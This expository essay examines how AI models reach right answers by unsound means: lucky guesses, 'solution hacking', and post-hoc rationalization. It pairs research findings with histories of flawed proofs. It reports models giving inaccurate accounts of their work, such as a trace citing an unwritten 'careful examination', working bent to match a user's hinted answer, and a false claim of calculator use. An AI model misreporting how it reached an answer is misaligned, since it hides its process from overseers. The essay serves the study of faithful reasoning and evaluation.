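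Suppose guesses succeed 10% of the time. A model that solves 30% of the questions and guesses on the other 70% gets another 7% right by luck, so guesses make up 7/37, or 19%, of its right answers. If the questions are harder and the model solves only 5%, it gets another 9.5% right by guessing, and guesses make up 66% of its right answers.

| Questions really solved | Guesses succeed 1% of the time | 10% | 50% |
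|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 0.4% | 4% | 18% |
| **30%** | 2% | 19% | 54% |
| **5%** | 16% | 66% | 90% |

The model behaves the same way throughout the table, guessing whenever it is stuck. Lucky guesses make up a larger share of correct answers on hard questions because there are fewer real solutions, so the larger share doesn't show that difficulty makes a model less careful. Outcome reward gives lucky guesses the same credit as real solutions.

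The form of the answer matters as much as the difficulty. A question with two possible answers, such as whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down, belongs in the right-hand column, while one that asks for a long formula belongs in the left-hand column or beyond it. Harder questions often have answers that are harder to guess, which counteracts the rise in the share of correct answers that are guesses. In the example above, the chance of a successful guess would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2% to keep that share at 19%.

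### The solution-hacking study

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models take shortcuts on science and mathematics questions. It defines *solution hacking* as giving a correct answer but, at an essential step, replacing the skill the question should test with a shortcut that doesn't independently establish the answer. A model might search numerically, try candidates until one fits, extend a pattern from a few cases, or recall a formula. The same techniques can be legitimate, as when a model tries every possible candidate.

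In one chemistry example, a model had to identify a salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, found that the percentage matched, and stopped. It never checked thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), though neither fits. In another, a model saw a sequence beginning 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessed a formula involving the golden ratio because it fitted the terms.

To get reliable labels, Ren and colleagues gave 300 solutions to experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry. Each solution went to one expert, who labeled it and later reviewed the label. The experts identified hacks in 35% of the solutions, but that figure isn't an estimate of how common hacks are, because the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions.

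They then built an automatic judge from three AI models that vote, with no model voting on its own solutions. The judge found 63 of the 103 hacks the experts had identified (61% recall). It also wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 solutions the experts considered clean, so about a third of its flags on this sample were wrong.

With this judge, the researchers compared textbook questions, competition questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts.

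| Questions | Solutions flagged, all models | Solutions flagged, strongest recent model in each family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The figures for all models exaggerate the effect of difficulty because only strong models answered the textbook questions, but the rise remains large without the weaker models. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, since PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark that asks for formulas, had a rate of only 16%. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than formulas, which fits the arithmetic of guessing.

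The definition of a hack requires a right answer, but these percentages also include wrong ones because the judge did not know which answers were correct. The judge flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's right answers to the two harder sets, the lowest share for any model. The highest was 44.1%, for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model from 2025.

That contrast comes almost entirely from how many questions each model really solved, because both gained a similar amount from shortcuts. GPT-4.1 answered 10.1% of all questions correctly, and its flagged right answers made up about 4.5% of all questions. For Gemini, the figures were 44.0% and about 3.6%.

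Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed more hacks than it falsely reported. But with the judge's error rates on the expert sample, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. A separate correction, based on how often experts disagreed with an earlier version of the judge, raised the estimates for the three strongest models, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. So the judge probably undercounts hacks on hard questions, but the published rates are not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

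### Shortcuts that are not luck

In the study's main mathematical example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number, N. The model calculated that the sixth root of N is about 200,162, so the primes had to be near that number. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, then multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one gave N. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack, partly because the model verified only that its candidate primes multiply to N.

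But for this question, finding six primes that multiply to N proves the answer, because every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, apart from the order of the factors. The model's answer is certain as long as it tested the primes and multiplied correctly. The method would also work on similar questions, because the sixth root of the product always lies between the smallest and largest of the six primes, and primes of this size are usually close together.

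The model's argument was sound and didn't depend on luck, though it may have avoided the number theory that the examiner wanted to test. The study's opening illustration has the same weakness, because it presents trying numbers in a quadratic equation as a hack. A quadratic has at most two roots, so anyone who finds two different numbers that satisfy it exactly has found all its roots. The thallium example is different because many compounds could in principle have the same percentage of metal, so a match with one doesn't rule out the others.

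A correct answer from an inconclusive shortcut isn't necessarily luck. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about 43% of its flagged solutions and 42% of its unflagged ones. Its shortcuts therefore did about as well as its derivations, perhaps because it used them on questions whose answers were easy to recognize. GPT-4.1 was right in only about 7% of its flagged solutions, so its successes are much better described as luck. The term "solution hacking" covers both kinds of shortcut, along with valid searches and accurate recall of known results.

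Ren and colleagues also tried telling models not to take shortcuts. Under the strictest instruction, a model had to state its planned derivation in advance and mark key steps as derived or guessed. A milder instruction explained how the grading worked and allowed legitimate searches. Both let the model reply that it could not solve the question rigorously. Three models made 1,008 attempts at hard questions under each condition.

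| Instruction | Right | Right and not flagged | Flagged, right or wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Milder | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

The researchers reason that if the models could have properly derived the answers they reached by shortcuts, forbidding shortcuts should have increased the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived. It did not do so overall, but on competition mathematics, instructing models to show that their answer was the only possible one raised this share from 51.9% to 56.2%. So models sometimes took shortcuts on questions they could have solved properly.

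The strictest instruction also reduced the share of right answers by 8.2 percentage points, and 3.4 of those points came from solutions that the judge would have accepted. The experiment does not separate luck from tacit reasoning, because a model that could reliably find an answer but could not write out the derivation would decline to answer, just like a model that had only been guessing.

### "Lucky guesses" in a small model

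Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, report an even higher figure, but they define a lucky guess very differently. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, twice on each of 500 school-level word problems and compared its internal activations layer by layer to calculate a stability score from 0 to 1. They counted a correct answer as a lucky guess if its score was below 0.65, which made 249 of the 305 correct answers (82%) lucky.

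A low stability score shows that the model's activations differed between runs, but it doesn't show that the model's method would fail on similar problems. Two runs might reach an answer by different sound routes. Low stability also didn't go with lower accuracy in the study. The model was right on 249 of 400 problems with low stability (62%) and on 56 of 100 with high stability (56%). The problems require a numerical answer and aren't multiple choice, so blind guessing is unlikely to have succeeded so often.

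The paper is also inconsistent. An appendix table lists all 305 correct answers as lucky guesses and none as stable. Neither figure reliably estimates how often the model was lucky.

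## Arguments written after the answer

In post-hoc rationalization, the author starts with an answer that comes from a belief, a memory or a hint, then chooses steps because they lead to it. For example, a student might find the answer 12 in the back of the book and adjust the working until it gives 12.

An argument written after the answer often fails at its hardest step, because a writer who already has the conclusion has little reason to doubt a step that leads to it. The writer can also usually argue about as fluently for the opposite conclusion, because the argument did not determine the answer. Neither sign proves that an argument was written this way, since honest attempts also tend to fail at the hardest step, and a good debater can defend either side of a question while knowing which is right.

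### The fundamental theorem of algebra

A root of a polynomial such as x³ − 2x + 5 is a value of x that makes the polynomial zero. According to the fundamental theorem of algebra, every polynomial of degree 1 or more has a root among the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are real and i is a square root of −1.

In 1629 Albert Girard claimed that an equation of degree n has n solutions, without saying what kind of numbers they were. According to MacTutor's *The fundamental theorem of algebra*, mathematicians came to regard this as self-evident and thought they only had to show that the solutions were complex numbers. They had formulas for equations up to degree 4 and may have expected similar ones for higher degrees. If so, they had a bad reason for a true belief, because Niels Abel later proved that no such general formula exists for degree 5.

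Gottfried Leibniz disagreed. The theorem implies that every real polynomial is a product of real factors of degree 1 or 2, and in 1702 he asserted that x⁴ + a⁴ has no such factors. But it does:

x⁴ + a⁴ = (x² + √2ax + a²)(x² − √2ax + a²)

Leonhard Euler refuted Leibniz's counterexample in 1742 and asserted the theorem in a letter that October. In December he admitted to Christian Goldbach that he could not fully prove it.

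Jean d'Alembert made the first serious attempt to prove the fundamental theorem of algebra in 1746. He changed the equation's constant term to get an equation he could solve, then moved the term back to its original value in small steps, following the root as it moved. He assumed without proof that each small step had a root nearby. Victor Puiseux proved this in 1851, but his proof used the fundamental theorem itself. D'Alembert also lacked a good argument that the small steps would reach the original value.

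In 1749 Euler tried to split a polynomial repeatedly into two factors of half its degree. This worked for degree 4, but he only sketched the argument for higher degrees, and he calculated with roots whose existence he had not shown. Joseph-Louis Lagrange filled the other gaps in 1772 but still assumed that the roots existed. Pierre-Simon Laplace made the same assumption in 1795, in a proof short enough to follow here for degree 6.

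Suppose a real polynomial of degree 6 has six roots of some unknown kind, r₁ to r₆. For any real number t, form a new polynomial whose roots are the values of

rᵢ + rⱼ + t·rᵢrⱼ

for each pair of the original roots. There are 15 pairs, so the new polynomial has degree 15. Its coefficients do not change if we reorder the r's, and from this it follows that they are real. A real polynomial of odd degree always has a real root, so for every t at least one pair gives a real value. There are infinitely many values of t but only 15 pairs, so some pair must give a real value for two different t's. Subtracting one value from the other shows that rᵢrⱼ is real, and then rᵢ + rⱼ is real too. The two roots therefore satisfy

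x² − (rᵢ + rⱼ)x + rᵢrⱼ = 0

and the quadratic formula shows that they are complex numbers. For degrees with more factors of 2, such as 8, Laplace repeated the step, which removes one factor of 2 each time.

All of this is correct if the six roots exist, but Laplace never showed that they do. The theorem states that roots exist and are complex numbers, and he proved only that any roots must be complex. In his 1799 doctoral thesis, Carl Friedrich Gauss objected to calculating with roots that might not exist, and wrote that he "thoroughly" disapproved of this type of argument.

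Gauss's own proof had a gap. He considered the curves in the plane on which the real part of the polynomial is zero, and the curves on which the imaginary part is zero. On a large enough circle, points from the two kinds of curve alternate. If every curve that enters the circle also leaves it, a curve of one kind must cross a curve of the other somewhere inside, and the crossing point is a root. Gauss did not prove that the curves leave. He wrote in a footnote that "nobody has raised any doubts about this" and offered to prove it on another occasion (quoted in translation in Basu and Velleman, *On Gauss's First Proof of the Fundamental Theorem of Algebra*, 2017). *A Singular Mathematical Promenade* (2016) calls the footnote "a proof by intimidation". *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* points out that the gap remained when Gauss reworked the proof 50 years later. Alexander Ostrowski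 filled it only in 1920.

Gauss's contemporaries found no fault with his proof. The older proofs also kept their reputation in France, and an 1828 edition of Lagrange's treatise on equations still described them as completely satisfactory.

In this history, the mathematicians clearly believed the theorem before they wrote their proofs, but it is less clear that the belief determined their steps. Euler, Lagrange and Laplace shared a premise that nearly everyone accepted, which someone can do without bending an argument toward a wanted conclusion. Euler's letter to Goldbach also shows that he could believe the theorem and still see that he had not proved it. Gauss comes closer to bending the argument, because he saw the missing step in other people's proofs and excused one in his own.

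### Saccheri and the parallel postulate

Girolamo Saccheri reasoned in a similar way toward a false conclusion. Euclid's fifth postulate implies that a straight line has only one parallel through any given point outside it. In a 1733 book, Saccheri tried to prove the postulate from Euclid's other assumptions. He drew a four-sided figure with two equal sides at right angles to its base. The two upper angles must be equal, so they are both right, both obtuse or both acute. If they are right angles, the fifth postulate follows, so he set out to refute the other two cases.

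According to *Proposition XXIII of Saccheri's Euclides*, Saccheri correctly refuted the obtuse case, which conflicts with Euclid's assumption that straight lines can be extended without end. According to MacTutor, he showed that the acute case leads to straight lines that approach each other forever without meeting. He also found that triangles would have a maximum area. These results are strange, but they do not contradict one another or anything else he had assumed. He nevertheless concluded that the acute case was "absolutely false" because it was "repugnant to the nature of straight lines", though MacTutor mentions some doubt about whether he meant this seriously. His results are now theorems of hyperbolic geometry, which is as consistent as Euclid's.

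Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's fifth postulate by contradiction, but where he needed a contradiction he relied on his opinion of what straight lines are like. Laplace similarly assumed that polynomials have roots of some kind instead of proving it. Both men had strong reasons to expect their conclusions, since equations kept turning out to have solutions and Euclid's geometry had worked for two thousand years. Laplace's conclusion, the fundamental theorem of algebra, is true, but Saccheri's is false because the fifth postulate does not follow from Euclid's other assumptions.

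Ranking these arguments by how much of each was correct would not have predicted this. Saccheri's long chain of deductions was more correct than d'Alembert's hasty paper or Euler's sketch of the general case. But his correct steps did not support his conclusion, because it depended on the one step that was missing.

### Asking a model the same question both ways

Letters can show what Euler believed before he had a proof, but an overseer has no such record for a model. Arcuschin and colleagues instead asked models each question in both directions, to see whether they would argue for incompatible answers.

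In one example, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reason was that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of a place in the Southern Hemisphere. By the same reasoning, Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. But when asked whether it is, the model wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reason was that places on different continents are not south of each other in any practical sense.

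The researchers built 4,834 such pairs, about places, books, films and similar things, and sampled ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. Across all questions of that type, its answers had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points. The correct answer to the question it did worse on had to be the opposite of the answer it leaned toward.

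| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs, partly because the model often gave no clear answer. This happened at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and slightly more pairs met the conditions because the model now sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

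Faulty recall is another possible explanation besides rationalization. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then derive its answer from those facts. In 52% of flagged pairs for the median model, the facts changed but the argument didn't, for example when a model gave two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models picked facts to suit the answer, but faulty recall could produce many of these cases. Faulty recall can't explain the 18% in which the model kept the same facts and changed only its argument, as Gemini did with the river.

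Some questions may also have been ambiguous. Before the researchers improved their filter, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%, so ambiguity had caused much of the apparent inconsistency. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. This would change GPT-4o-mini's rate only slightly, but it could account for all 18 of DeepSeek R1's flagged pairs.

In most flagged pairs, the model got one of the two questions right, sometimes with a flawless argument. Gemini's point about hemispheres, for example, is a good reason why the Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro. But if a bias toward "no" determined that answer, the argument was still a rationalization, and the answer was right by luck, because the same bias gives a wrong answer when the question is reversed. A reader who saw only the correct response would find nothing wrong with it.

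### Unacknowledged shortcuts in hard mathematics

The same paper describes the Putnam solution in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a "careful examination" that it never wrote down. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 Putnam problems with hard-to-guess answers and kept only the solutions with correct answers. An AI judge identified the steps that each stated argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. The researchers then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand, looking for clearly illogical steps that the model presented as sound.

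The six models were an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of three developers. Each developer's reasoning model took such shortcuts in a smaller share of its correct solutions than its ordinary model did, and the gap between the two kinds of model was 17.1 percentage points. The reasoning models also solved many more problems. DeepSeek's R1 solved 172 of the 215, compared with 81 for its ordinary model, V3.

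A model might write a bad argument because it remembers the answer from its training data. To test this, the researchers used the 2024 exam, which was released after the models' training data ended. The judge still flagged 17 cases, and a review confirmed 14 of them, so memory can't explain all the shortcuts. The shortcuts also clustered on certain problems. When models retried problems where they had taken a shortcut, they took another 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% overall. This fits the idea that arguments fail where they are hardest to make, but any solver would have trouble in the same places on a hard problem.

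R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified these same steps as illogical when the researchers asked about them in a separate conversation. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors. But people often make leaps while writing that they would reject on rereading, and the models may also have missed the errors at first. In that case, the trace would be a faithful record of a bad argument. Claude's "careful examination" is stronger evidence of an unfaithful trace, because the examination either happened somewhere the trace does not show or did not happen at all.

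All the models in both experiments date from 2024 or 2025. For the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rejudge some of the responses, and the results hardly changed. But the responses still came from the old models, so the rates should not be applied to current ones. Arcuschin and colleagues expect the shortcuts to continue unless training changes, because outcome reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct.

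### Tracing how a model got its answer

Researchers can sometimes look for the source of an answer inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute consists of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given question, then suppressed some of them in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

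In this study, the model added 36 and 59 one way and described another. One group of features estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model's description didn't match this process because a model learns to add and to explain addition separately. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the method taught in school.

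The model also used some of these features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the publication year, 1995, in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model reached that year partly by adding the volume number to a year just before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

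The study also includes a rationalization prompted by a hint. The model was asked to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, and the tracing showed that it instead divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. So the false step came where the argument required a number the model couldn't calculate.

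The researchers then changed the user's answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, changing the suggested answer did not affect the result. When they asked for the cosine without a hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. It was probably guessing, though the tracing might have missed some real calculation.

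These are selected cases from one small model released in 2024. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried. The examples prove that such rationalization happens but provide little evidence of how often. In another 2025 test, Anthropic put hints in questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and found that the models sometimes used the hints without mentioning them.

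### Disturbing the question while the answer holds

If an argument produces an answer, anything that ruins the argument should usually change the answer too. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to a question that leave a model's answer correct but spoil its reasoning. Their method, MATCHA, first inserts random tokens into the question, about one for every five already there. It then replaces some of them with tokens chosen to disturb the reasoning as much as possible while affecting the answer as little as possible. One AI judge checks that the question still means the same thing, and another checks the reasoning.

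One question asked how many balloons three children have in total if they have 9, 5 and 2. The inserted text included the nonsense word "amps-bal". A small version of DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 16, but in its explanation it then treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth child with 2 balloons and got 18.

The table shows the results for questions that each model had answered correctly before the change, averaged over two sets of mathematics problems and one set of common-sense questions.

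| Model | Right answer, right reasoning | Right answer, wrong reasoning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.1% | 13.7% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 11.9% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.6% | 11.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42.2% | 11.1% | 46.7% |

The answers were not very robust, despite the paper's title. In all five models, the inserted text made the answer wrong far more often than it spoiled only the reasoning. About a fifth of the answers that stayed right had bad reasoning, though for Qwen the figure was about 6%. Choosing the tokens carefully also mattered less than one might expect. In a comparison using Llama on multi-step problems, random insertions alone produced a right answer with wrong reasoning 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

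Jiang and colleagues made every model give its answer before its reasoning, so all the explanations were post hoc. This means we can't learn from the study how often a model that reasons first has already settled on its answer. Researchers investigate that in other ways, such as cutting reasoning traces short. Answering first also made the models much worse at mathematics. Llama got only 16.1% of the multi-step problems right even before any change. The models were also small and are now old.

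The study does show that a model can write a bad explanation for an answer it got right by other means, and that it doesn't always make the explanation fit the answer. In the balloon example, the model's explanation reached 18, and the model went back to check the question because 18 didn't match the 16 it had already given. The mismatch makes the error easier to find than a false cosine chosen to match the user's answer.

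### Good arguments composed afterwards

An argument can be valid even if its author knew the conclusion first. In the 16th century Girolamo Cardano knew that 4 solves the equation x³ = 15x + 4, but the general formula gave

∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

which seemed to make no sense, because no real number has a negative square. Someone who knew the answer had a reason to look for rules that would turn this expression into 4. Rafael Bombelli published such rules in 1572. They give (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121, so the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, and their sum is 4. Those rules are now the ordinary arithmetic of complex numbers.

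Mathematicians also repaired the early proofs of the fundamental theorem. Gauss gave a complete proof in 1816 by Euler's approach, using symbols that did not stand for roots. Laplace's proof became valid once mathematicians could construct a number system in which a given polynomial has all its roots. Jean-Robert Argand simplified d'Alembert's idea in 1814. He argued that the size of a polynomial must be smallest at some point, and that if it were not zero there, a small move could make it smaller still. Mathematicians did not prove that this smallest value exists until about a century after Gauss's criticism. *The Fundamental Theorem of Algebra in ACL2* (2018) describes a computer-checked proof that follows d'Alembert. Basu and Velleman found an elementary way to repair Gauss's first proof, by following all the curves inward from the circle at once until two of them meet.

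Knowing the answer first matters only when the reader can't check every step, because the argument then counts as evidence only if the author would have had more trouble writing it for a false conclusion. In terms of odds,

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of such an argument if the answer is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, which is odds of 9 to 1. The model writes a convincing argument for 95% of its true answers and 80% of its false ones. A convincing argument then raises the odds that an answer is right only to about 10.7 to 1, or 91%. If a checker rejects enough bad arguments that only 10% of the false answers still have a convincing one, the odds rise to 85.5 to 1, or nearly 99%, even though the model writes the same way as before.

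A rationalized answer may also come from a reliable source, as the sum 95 did, but readers can't tell from the explanation whether the source was reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote confident working for both a sum it could do and a cosine it couldn't compute, and its answer to the cosine problem was right only if the user's arithmetic was.

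## Sound arguments with a local fault

Sometimes the written argument is how the author really reached the conclusion, and it is sound except for one step. The rest of the argument is then good evidence of the author's skill. But an error confined to one step can be very hard to correct. In the best-known example, 86 years passed between the discovery of the error and a proof of the theorem.

### Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem

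According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map in the plane so that regions that share a border have different colors. Regions that meet only at a point may have the same color. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879.

Kempe first needed the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbors. To see why, draw a dot in each region and a line between the dots of each pair of neighbors, so that no lines cross. It follows from a formula of Euler's that v dots, if there are at least three, have at most 3v − 6 such lines. Each line makes two regions neighbors of each other, so adding up every region's neighbors gives

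total ≤ 2(3v − 6) = 6v − 12

The average is therefore less than six, and some region has five or fewer.

We remove such a region, color the smaller map by the same method, and then put the region back. The region can take the fourth color if its neighbors use only three, but it is harder to color if they use all four.

Suppose the restored region has four neighbors, colored red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. The red neighbor and every region reachable from it through only red and blue regions form what is now called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and blue throughout the chain never gives two neighboring regions the same color. If the chain doesn't include the blue neighbor, the swap turns the red neighbor blue and frees red for the restored region. If it does include the blue neighbor, the chain and the restored region contain a closed ring with the green neighbor on one side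 and the yellow neighbor on the other. The green-yellow chain that starts at the green neighbor can't cross this ring to reach the yellow one, so swapping its colors turns the green neighbor yellow and frees green.

With five neighbors, one color appears twice. If the two neighbors of that color are side by side, much the same argument works. Otherwise the order is, for example, green, red, green, blue, yellow. If the red neighbor has no red-blue chain to the blue neighbor, or no red-yellow chain to the yellow one, a single swap frees red. If it has both, there are two rings:

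- The red-yellow ring separates the first green neighbor from the blue one. A green-blue swap can therefore turn the first green neighbor blue without affecting the blue one.
- The red-blue ring separates the second green neighbor from the yellow one. A green-yellow swap can therefore turn the second green neighbor yellow without affecting the yellow one.

Kempe made both swaps and concluded that green was free. Each swap works alone, but the first can make the second fail. Both rings contain red regions, so they can cross at a red region. The green-blue swap may then turn part of the red-blue ring green, opening a gap. The green-yellow chain can now pass through the gap to the yellow neighbor, and the second swap turns that neighbor green.

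In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. Sipka writes in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that the rest of the mathematical community had missed the subtlety. Heawood's map can be colored with four colors in another way, so it refutes Kempe's argument but not the theorem.

### What survived of Kempe's proof

Kempe's argument does prove that five colors are enough. The only difficult case is a region whose five neighbors all have different colors, numbered 1 to 5 in order around it. If the chain of colors 1 and 3 from the first neighbor doesn't reach the third, swapping the two colors in that chain frees color 1 for the region. If it does, it separates the second neighbor from the fourth, so swapping colors 2 and 4 in the chain from the second neighbor frees color 2. Either case needs only one swap, so no other swap can interfere with it.

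Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976 by extending Kempe's approach. Both proofs assume that some map needs five colors and consider the smallest such map. They list arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any map, and try to show that none can appear in that smallest map. Kempe's list consisted of regions with up to five neighbors, and his argument failed only for regions with five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with more than a thousand larger arrangements, which they checked by computer. According to *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Haken liked to say "We did the last 20 percent", because earlier generations had done the rest.

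Mathematicians still use Kempe's chains. MathWorld describes a 2026 theorem by Wang about colorings in which each region has its own list of allowed colors. The theorem gives conditions under which chain swaps can turn any such coloring into any other. Wang credits ChatGPT with help on two parts of the argument.

Kempe's proof is also a procedure for coloring maps, and whether it succeeds can depend on the order in which it considers the regions. *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) measured how often it fails. Five groups wrote separate programs and tested them on five maps where the method was already known to sometimes fail. They tried all 362,880 orderings of the regions in each nine-region map, and at least as many random orderings for each larger map.

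| Map | Regions | Lowest failure rate | Highest | Average of the five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritsch | 9 | 3.6% | 14.1% | 11.8% |
| Soifer | 9 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Poussin | 15 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Errera | 17 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| Heawood | 25 | 0.4% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

The groups got different rates even on the two smallest maps, where they had all tried the same orderings, because their programs or their ways of counting failures differed. The averages are therefore rough, and they overstate how often the method fails on ordinary maps, since these five were known counterexamples. The method always works on maps with eight regions or fewer, but it can fail on real maps as well as artificial ones. Stan Wagon found an ordering of the 48 contiguous US states, plus Lake Michigan and the surrounding ocean, for which the method gets stuck at Illinois.

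Gethner and colleagues also wrote a program that made further random swaps whenever it got stuck. It colored every map in every run, usually after 11 or fewer extra swaps, but they did not know whether the program would always work.

Kempe's method colors most maps correctly, so its successes are not luck. If a model used it to color a particular map, the answer would usually be right, and anyone could check it. But Kempe claimed that the method always works, and a single failure refutes that. His proof was also not repairable in the sense used here. Although the error affected few cases, correcting the five-neighbor case took a great deal of new mathematics.

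### Flaws that readers misjudged

Readers can also overestimate how serious a fault is. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, but unique factorization fails in some larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be split further. A system's class number measures how badly unique factorization fails, and is 1 when it holds. Gauss conjectured, in slightly different terms, that mathematicians already knew every system with class number 1 that comes from the square root of a negative number.

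Kurt Heegner, an outsider who had worked in electronics for many years, published a proof in *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952). He argued that every such system leads to a whole-number solution of

y² = 2x(x³ + 1)

The only solutions have x equal to −1, 0, 1 or 2, and none of them leads to a new system. Caeiro and Darmon describe the same strategy in modern terms, as a search for points with whole-number coordinates on a curve.

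To get these solutions, Heegner needed certain functions to take whole-number values at particular points, and he stated without proof that they do. A reviewer wrote in 1954 that he could not understand several parts of the proofs, and mathematicians came to believe that the proof had a gap. In *Heegner Points*, Birch (2004) recalls hearing that the paper was wrong, first reading it in 1966, and deciding by the end of 1967 that it was right. The proof relied on results in an old algebra textbook by Heinrich Weber, which hardly anyone still knew well. Birch describes Heegner's style as "amateurish and rather mystical" and says nobody had tried very hard to understand him.

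Heegner died in 1965. Harold Stark solved the problem independently in 1966, and in 1969 he showed that a fairly elementary argument could fill the supposed gap, so Heegner's proof had been essentially right.

S. J. Patterson, who reviewed *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* again in 2011, thinks some of the early skepticism was justified. Heegner was the first to use the full theory in Weber's book to solve an open problem, and the literature on that theory contained mistakes, so a careful reader in 1952 could not be sure that the results he cited were correct. But readers went further and treated a step they could not follow as wrong. An AI judge makes the same mistake when it marks a step as wrong because it can't find support for it.

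Camille Jordan's proof of his curve theorem also had a worse reputation than it deserved. The theorem is that a closed curve in the plane that doesn't cross itself divides the rest of the plane into exactly two parts, an inside and an outside. Oswald Veblen complained in 1905 that Jordan had assumed the theorem for polygons without proving it and had left out other details. Later writers called Jordan's proof invalid and credited Veblen with the first correct one.

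Thomas Hales read Jordan's proof to find the error, which he wanted to mention in a paper of his own. In *Jordan's Proof of the Jordan Curve Theorem* (2007), he reports that he found nothing objectionable. He then wrote to several of the proof's critics, and each admitted having no direct knowledge of an error. The omission that Veblen complained about was minor, because Jordan needed only a weaker fact about polygons. One can prove it by drawing a ray from a point and counting how often the ray crosses the polygon. Whether the count is odd or even doesn't depend on the ray's direction, and it distinguishes points inside the polygon from points outside.

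Hales may be a little generous. Michael Reeken, another mathematician who knew the proof well, told him that it was "essentially correct" but did not present the details satisfactorily. Hales also allows that later mathematicians may have filled the gaps so completely that modern readers have trouble seeing them. A step that seemed doubtful in 1905 may look routine to someone who learned the missing argument as a student.

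### Why mathematicians accept broken proofs

The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that mathematicians often accept a proof that they know or suspect is broken. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* uses "broken" as it is used here, and calls a proof "fixable" if it can be repaired without significant new mathematics. A broken proof can still be fixable, because a repair that uses only existing methods can require real ingenuity.

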